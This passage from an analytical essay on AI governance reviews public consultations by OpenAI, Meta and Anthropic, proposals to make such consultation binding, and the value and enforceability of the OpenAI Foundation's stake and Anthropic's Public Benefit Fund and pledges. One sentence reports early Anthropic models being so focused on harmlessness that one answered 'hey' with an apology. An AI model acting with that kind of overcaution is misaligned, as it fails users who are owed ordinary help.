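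The participants lived in 19 countries, including Kenya, and about a third were in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

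Participants agreed with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and OpenAI had already trained that model on data about human preferences. They did not review the document itself, so the 80% figure does not mean that the public approved it.

Researchers used AI to help turn the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered planned products, safety policy and risks that the survey could not reveal, such as the use of AI for mass political persuasion. Such risks can justify rejecting a popular proposal, since participants had judged single conversations without considering wider effects. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether the wording matched what they had meant. OpenAI also said it would be less likely to change its most important rules, which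 override the others.

OpenAI says in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

### Anthropic's surveys and its request for hard questions

Anthropic's recent consultations are much larger, but they collect opinions instead of rules. In November and December 2025, the company surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans. Anthropic (2026) reported that 64% feared job losses from AI and 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking. Almost half ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes.

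That December, the company also had an AI system interview Claude users about their hopes and fears. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the participants came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. But the interviews included only Claude users, so the Kenyan patient, who may be at risk from a model she has never used, could not have taken part.

In July 2026 Anthropic began an advertising campaign asking everyone to send in their hardest questions about AI, with a commercial that implied the technology could kill us all (Landymore, 2026, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*). The company promised to report publicly on the specific actions it takes in response, according to The Stable's *Anthropic invites the world to ask hard questions about AI*. If those reports name decisions that Anthropic changed, outsiders will be able to judge whether the questions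 had any effect. But Anthropic chooses which questions to act on, and a question about jobs does not specify what the company should do about them.

There is no public sign that Anthropic has held another vote on Claude's constitution since 2023.

### How much power the companies gave up

Ovadya and colleagues place both Meta's forums and Anthropic's 2023 experiment at L1, the advisory level, on the Democracy Levels scale, which runs from L0 to L5. The other ratings here are based on their definitions.

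| Exercise | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants (2023) | L0 | The teams tested methods, and OpenAI gave the public no role in a particular decision. |
| Meta's Community Forums | L1 | Representative groups gave advice, which Meta could interpret as it liked. |
| Anthropic's public constitution (2023) | L1 | The public wrote principles, but Anthropic decided afterwards which to use in Claude. |
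| OpenAI's Model Spec survey (2025) | L1 | The answers led to changes, but internal reviewers had the final say and had not committed to fixed criteria. |
| Anthropic's surveys and interviews (2025) | L0 | People described hopes and fears without making a joint recommendation. |
| Anthropic's hard questions (2026) | L0 | People sent in questions individually, and no vote or discussion turned them into advice. |

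A generous reader could rate Anthropic's surveys L1, since the answers may inform the company's decisions. That rating would be no higher than the 2023 experiment's, although the interviews reached about 80 times as many people.

### Market research or a first step

Critics regard these exercises as market research, in which the company learns what people like and gets credit for listening but keeps all the power. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners, which found that commercial laboratories tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow questions, and seldom when deciding what to build. The main experiments fit this description. Participants gave their views on a chatbot's honesty and manners, but nobody asked them whether to release anything like the hospital-software model. Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover a company's organisational decisions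 and could distract people from them.

Consultations that look for agreement can also leave out the hardest questions. In Anthropic's experiment, one statement put the common good ahead of individual rights and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the public's constitution left the model to resolve the conflict.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That description is partly unfair, because a statement needed strong support in both groups. But the software formed those groups from voting patterns, so a minority whose members voted like everyone else had no separate protection. The principle about people with disabilities, for example, passed because other participants supported it.

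Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies and the public need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. Anthropic's experience supports them. Early versions of its two models were so focused on harmlessness that one answered "hey" with an apology for its previous responses. The public's principles included choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans" and the one that was "more convenient". If Anthropic had promised to use all 75 principles in Claude, it would have committed to a flawed first draft.

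This reply has become less convincing. Three years after the first experiments, none of these exercises has reached L2, even though L2 would let a company keep its veto. OpenAI, for example, could have promised before its 2025 survey to adopt any change that 80% of participants supported, unless its safety staff explained in writing why it was dangerous. Reviewers could still have refused a harmful proposal, but they would have had to justify the refusal by a standard set in advance.

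### What would make consultation binding

Managers can usually withdraw a promise on a company's website whenever they like. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests changes to company governance that would give the public a more secure role. One is a stakeholder council, with a rotating membership of experts and ordinary people, that would consider the most contentious questions. It could hold a seat on the board or have a contract with the company, as Meta's Oversight Board does.

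A seat on Anthropic's seven-member board would give the council information and a vote, but the other six members could outvote it. A contract could give the council more power if the company agreed to follow its decisions and the council could sue if the company didn't. Like OpenAI's safety committee, the council would also need its own staff to check what the company told it.

A golden share would be stronger still, because it would let an outside organisation stop the company in defined circumstances, whatever other shareholders wanted. If a company's charter gave the council a golden share with a veto over any model above a certain level of hacking skill, the council's decision on the hospital-software model would be binding, which is L3. If every such model also had to go to the council automatically, that would be L4. But the people who already control a company would have to agree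 to create the share, and at Anthropic that means persuading the founders.

The Collective Intelligence Project also suggests that a purpose trust could act as the company's parent. At the clothing maker Patagonia, for example, a trust holds all the voting shares. Such a trust would protect the mission from investors, but it would not give the public a say unless the public helped to choose the trustees. It could also make it harder to raise the enormous sums AI developers need. Anthropic already has a trust that elects directors, so a simpler step would be for its trustees to give one of their four board seats to someone nominated by a citizens' panel. This would not require a new class of shares, but the trustees could choose someone else at the next election.

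Another option is to give employees more votes. When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it created employee shares with ten votes each. But the Collective Intelligence Project also worries that staff who own shares may put their own gains first. An advantage of a council is that its members need not own shares, work for the company or live in the same country. A council could recruit people in Kenya, as OpenAI's survey did, and give them a vote that binds the company.

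## What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to share, and who decides

Public consultation has not given the Kenyan patient a say over any AI company, but she might still gain from promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to use part of their wealth for the public. Someone who judges control mainly by its results needs to know how much these promises are worth, who will benefit and whether the companies could go back on them.

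### The cap on OpenAI investors' returns

When OpenAI set up a business in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get no more than $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Once all investors had reached their caps, any further profits would go to the nonprofit that controlled the business. The arrangement therefore worked like a windfall clause with a top rate of 100%.

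OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits in October 2025. In its place, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of the shares and a warrant that entitles it to more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, valued the stake at about $130 billion and said it gave the foundation "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

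Sam Altman had defended the change in a letter to staff that May. He argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. If he is right, the charity gave up profits that OpenAI was unlikely to earn, but investors would also have lost little by keeping the first, very high limits. The case for removing the lower limits on later investors was stronger, because they might have reached those limits even if OpenAI did not dominate AGI.

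### When the old terms were better for the charity

Suppose OpenAI ends up with a total value of V to distribute, and the capped claims of its investors and staff add up to C. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have got nothing until V passed C, and V − C after that. Under the new terms, it gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, so V = C/0.74, or about 1.35C. The old terms would have been better for the nonprofit only if V turns out higher than that.

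If C were $1 trillion, the charity would break even at about $1.35 trillion.

| Value of OpenAI | Charity's part under the old terms | Charity's part now |
|---|---|---|
| $850 billion | $0 | $221 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

At OpenAI's valuation from the summer of 2026, used in the first row, the charity is far better off with its shares. In the last row it is $6.4 trillion worse off, or $800 for every person in the world. Taylor correctly points out that the charity's stake gains value as OpenAI succeeds, but the charity now gets 26 cents of each extra dollar, when it would have received the whole dollar once investors had reached their limits.

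Which terms were better overall depends on how likely enormous success is. If $850 billion and $10 trillion were the only possible outcomes, the old terms would be worth more on average if the larger one had more than about a 3.3% chance. Many people at AI companies would put the chance higher. But under the old terms the charity would probably have ended up with nothing, and the first $221 billion might do more good per dollar than money beyond that.

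The model leaves out several things. The Foundation can sell shares now, whereas under the old terms it might have waited decades for its first payment. C was also not fixed. If OpenAI had raised another $50 billion from investors whose returns were capped at 10 times their investment, C would have grown by $500 billion and the break-even point by about $676 billion.

The cap might also have made OpenAI smaller by putting investors off, which is the best argument for removing it. But for the charity to do as well without the cap as it would have under the old terms in the last row, the company would have to be worth about $35 trillion instead of $10 trillion, or the Foundation would have to own 90% of it instead of 26%. The warrant would help if the share price rose enough, but sales of new shares would reduce the Foundation's stake.

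Finally, the model measures only money. Not For Private Gain (2026) treats the cap as a limit on the influence investors would have if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. An investor who has made a trillion dollars can buy companies, newspapers and political support, whatever the charity does with its share.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has given away

By the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it the American charity with the most assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

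It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or 0.025% of what it held. The comparison is a little unfair, because it had owned the shares for only two months. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, citing a New York Times article, by early December it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

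The Foundation's main promise, a $25 billion commitment announced in October 2025, is much larger. The money is for health, including funding for scientists and open collections of medical data, and for "AI resilience", which means protecting hospitals, power grids, banks and other institutions from the dangers of AI. Both could help the Kenyan patient, and the resilience work might prevent the kind of attack that the hospital-software model would make easier. But Taylor gave no deadline for the $25 billion, and at $1 billion a year it would take 25 years to spend.

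The Not For Private Gain coalition thinks the Foundation is spending too slowly. The planned $1 billion was less than 1% of the Foundation's stake, then worth almost $200 billion. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, which would be about $10 billion. The coalition finds the pace especially surprising because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. But it credits the Foundation with hiring qualified people to run its programmes, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of medical research.

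Giving money away faster could also reduce the Foundation's power over OpenAI. If it sold half of its shares to fund grants, other shareholders would need about 77% of their votes, instead of about 90%, to dismiss a cautious director the Foundation wanted to keep.

The coalition also worries that the Foundation may pay for things that OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid for. In June 2026 the Foundation helped launch RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, by contrast, appeared to be contributing from their businesses.

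A much larger sum depends on OpenAI's proposal to give the American government 5% of the company. OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or use existing ones, perhaps including the Foundation's. At a valuation of $850 billion, if all the shares came from the Foundation's stake, $42.5 billion meant for all of humanity would go to a fund for Americans. If OpenAI issued new shares instead, every shareholder would bear part of the cost, and the Foundation would lose only about $11 billion.

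### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

No charity controls Anthropic, and it never capped its investors' returns. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), it announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value. Anthropic compares this to the share awards technology companies often promise executives for raising the share price, except that the public will benefit.

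The fund's 5% was worth about $74 billion on 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, so each has a claim to almost three times as much of the profits as the fund. The fund's shares carry no votes on general matters, so they would give it no influence over model releases.

The fund is a limited liability company owned entirely by Anthropic, which chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations". This argument is reasonable, because a charity can spend money only on charitable purposes, which might not include paying every worker in an occupation that AI had disrupted, whether or not they were poor.

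But this freedom makes the fund harder to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that limited liability companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations. Brian Mittendorf, chair of the accounting department at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.

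The website Token Runner, which says it is built with Anthropic's AI, compared the announcement with the document that registered Anthropic's shares for sale eight days later in *Five Percent, If* (2026). It found that Anthropic's board will decide what the fund pays out until the board approves another arrangement. The fund can donate, transfer or sell its shares, but it has no deadline for paying anything out. Anthropic's accounts do not treat the shares as outstanding while the fund holds them, so in accounting terms the company has not yet given anything away.

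The same directors must also keep the business running. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that contracts commit Anthropic to pay about $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. That is almost as much as the fund was worth. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sales, so it does not need the fund's money now, but directors in a future cash crisis might be tempted to delay the giving. The best safeguard against this at present is the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect most of the board.

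### Whether a tripling in value means 9% or 13%

The announcement and the registration document describe the extra 2% differently. The announcement promises it for every 50% increase in the share price "above a set baseline". If the baseline stays at the starting price of $83, each step is $41.50. At $249, three times the starting price, the shares would be four steps above the baseline, and the fund could hold 5% + 4 × 2% = 13%.

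According to the registration document, the price must instead rise 50% "above the prior share price milestone", so the milestones compound and fall at $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. A price of $249 passes only the first two, so the fund could hold 9%, which is the initial 5% plus 2% for each milestone passed.

| Share price | Multiple of $83 | Most the fund could hold if steps compound | Most it could hold if they do not |
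|---|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| $166 | 2 | 7% | 9% |
| $249 | 3 | 9% | 13% |
| $830 | 10 | 15% | 41% |

The registration document is more precise, and investors can sue over false statements in it, so 9% is the better figure. The true figure would be slightly lower, about 8.7%, because the new shares also increase the total.

The difference becomes large if Anthropic is very successful. After a tenfold rise, the fund could hold 41% of the company if the steps do not compound but only 15% if they do, compared with the OpenAI Foundation's original 26%. Someone who had read only the announcement could therefore expect the public to get almost three times as much as the rule allows.

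The rule also prevents a brief price jump from counting. The closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average over the ten days before new shares are added must be above it too. Even then, the board does not have to add shares.

Each step costs the other shareholders little compared with what they have gained. Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic would own about 0.98% after the fund received its extra shares, but Anthropic's shares would have risen in value by 50%.

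### The pledges by founders and staff

Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points of this. The founders own about 10% of the company and have pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which adds about 8 points. The rest comes from staff donations and the shares Anthropic adds to them.

The founders' pledge is therefore the largest part and the least secure. It was worth $112 billion at $83 a share, but Anthropic told investors that the pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could go back on the promise without breaking any law. The registration document limits the pledge to the founders' "personal equity in Anthropic", which would not cover any other investments they make. News reports sometimes describe it more broadly as 80% of the founders' wealth, as in Business Standard's *Anthropic commits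 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

Dario Amodei justifies the pledge by warning that AI could concentrate wealth so much that it would "break society". *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) quotes this warning from an essay Amodei published in January. If all seven founders keep the pledge, each will still have shares worth about $4 billion at the offer price. They will also keep their control over general votes, so the pledge addresses inequality in wealth but not in power.

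About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. Canelakes reports an estimate that staff have pledged $23 billion and that the company would contribute about $53 billion, at $95 a share. Shareholders bear the cost of the company's contribution, which was $541 million in 2025, or about 4% of operating expenses. Weinberg examined this cost before the listing, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

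Some of this money may take years to reach anyone. Most employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Many donors use donor-advised funds, accounts from which they recommend grants to charities. Donors cannot take back what they put in, but no law sets a deadline for paying it out.

### Which promises anyone could enforce

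| Promise | Is it binding? | Who chooses the recipients? | Can people outside the US benefit? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Yes, the charity owns them and must use them for its mission | The Foundation's board | Yes, the mission covers all of humanity | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| The Foundation's $25 billion | Only loosely, since it has no deadline | The Foundation's board | Yes, especially through medical research | The same officials, if the charity neglected its mission |
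| Anthropic's first 5% | The fund has the shares but need not pay anything out | Anthropic's board, for now | Possibly, but Anthropic has named no recipients | Nobody has a clear right to a payment |
| Anthropic's further 2% steps | No, the board can refuse | Anthropic's board, for now | Possibly | Nobody |
| The founders' 80% | No, each founder can withdraw | Each founder | Possibly | Nobody |

The Foundation's shares are the most secure because they already belong to a charity, and public officials can sue if it misuses them. But those officials would struggle to force it to spend faster. The $25 billion is not among the 20 concessions OpenAI made to them, and a director could honestly argue that the shares will be worth more later. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also direct the business, so most of the people who choose the grants are also responsible for the company's success.

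At Anthropic, a shareholder with at least $2 million of shares could accuse the directors of failing to balance profit against the public benefit. But the directors could reply that they serve the public mainly through safety research and cheap access for nonprofits. The announcement says that most of the company's work on its mission is done inside the company. A judge would be unlikely to order a particular payment from the fund.

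Anthropic could make its promise much stronger by signing a contract that entitles an independent charity to a fixed share of the fund each year. It could also let people outside the company choose the recipients. It has promised to publish more about how the fund will work, along with a report on its public benefit, so it may yet do some of this.

### How much would reach people outside the United States

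OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and neither company has excluded foreigners from its main promises. But much of the early giving has stayed in the United States. The OpenAI Foundation's second fund for community groups gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, all of them in 35 American states and Washington, D.C., according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Anthropic, separately from its fund, pledged $50 million through 2027 to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI also promised California's attorney general that the Foundation would hold charitable assets in the state for the benefit of Californians.

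This could change as the medical grants grow, since a new drug or an open collection of health data can help patients anywhere. Kenyans would still need to afford the drug, and the directors would decide which diseases to study.

Equal payments to everyone would do little at present. If the Foundation and Anthropic's fund each paid out 5% of their holdings of $200 billion and $74 billion a year, they would give away $13.7 billion annually. That would give each person in the world less than $2, or about $17 each if it went only to the poorest tenth. The money could do far more good if it paid for something people could not buy individually, such as a vaccine or better security for hospitals.

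Concentrating the money in this way gives the people who choose the projects a lot of power. A Kenyan hospital that hoped for a security grant might hesitate to criticise a release by the company whose shares would fund the grant, much as Pettit's theory of domination predicts. AI safety groups that depend on donations from Anthropic's founders and staff might likewise hesitate to criticise Anthropic, although outsiders rely on them to find out what the company is doing.
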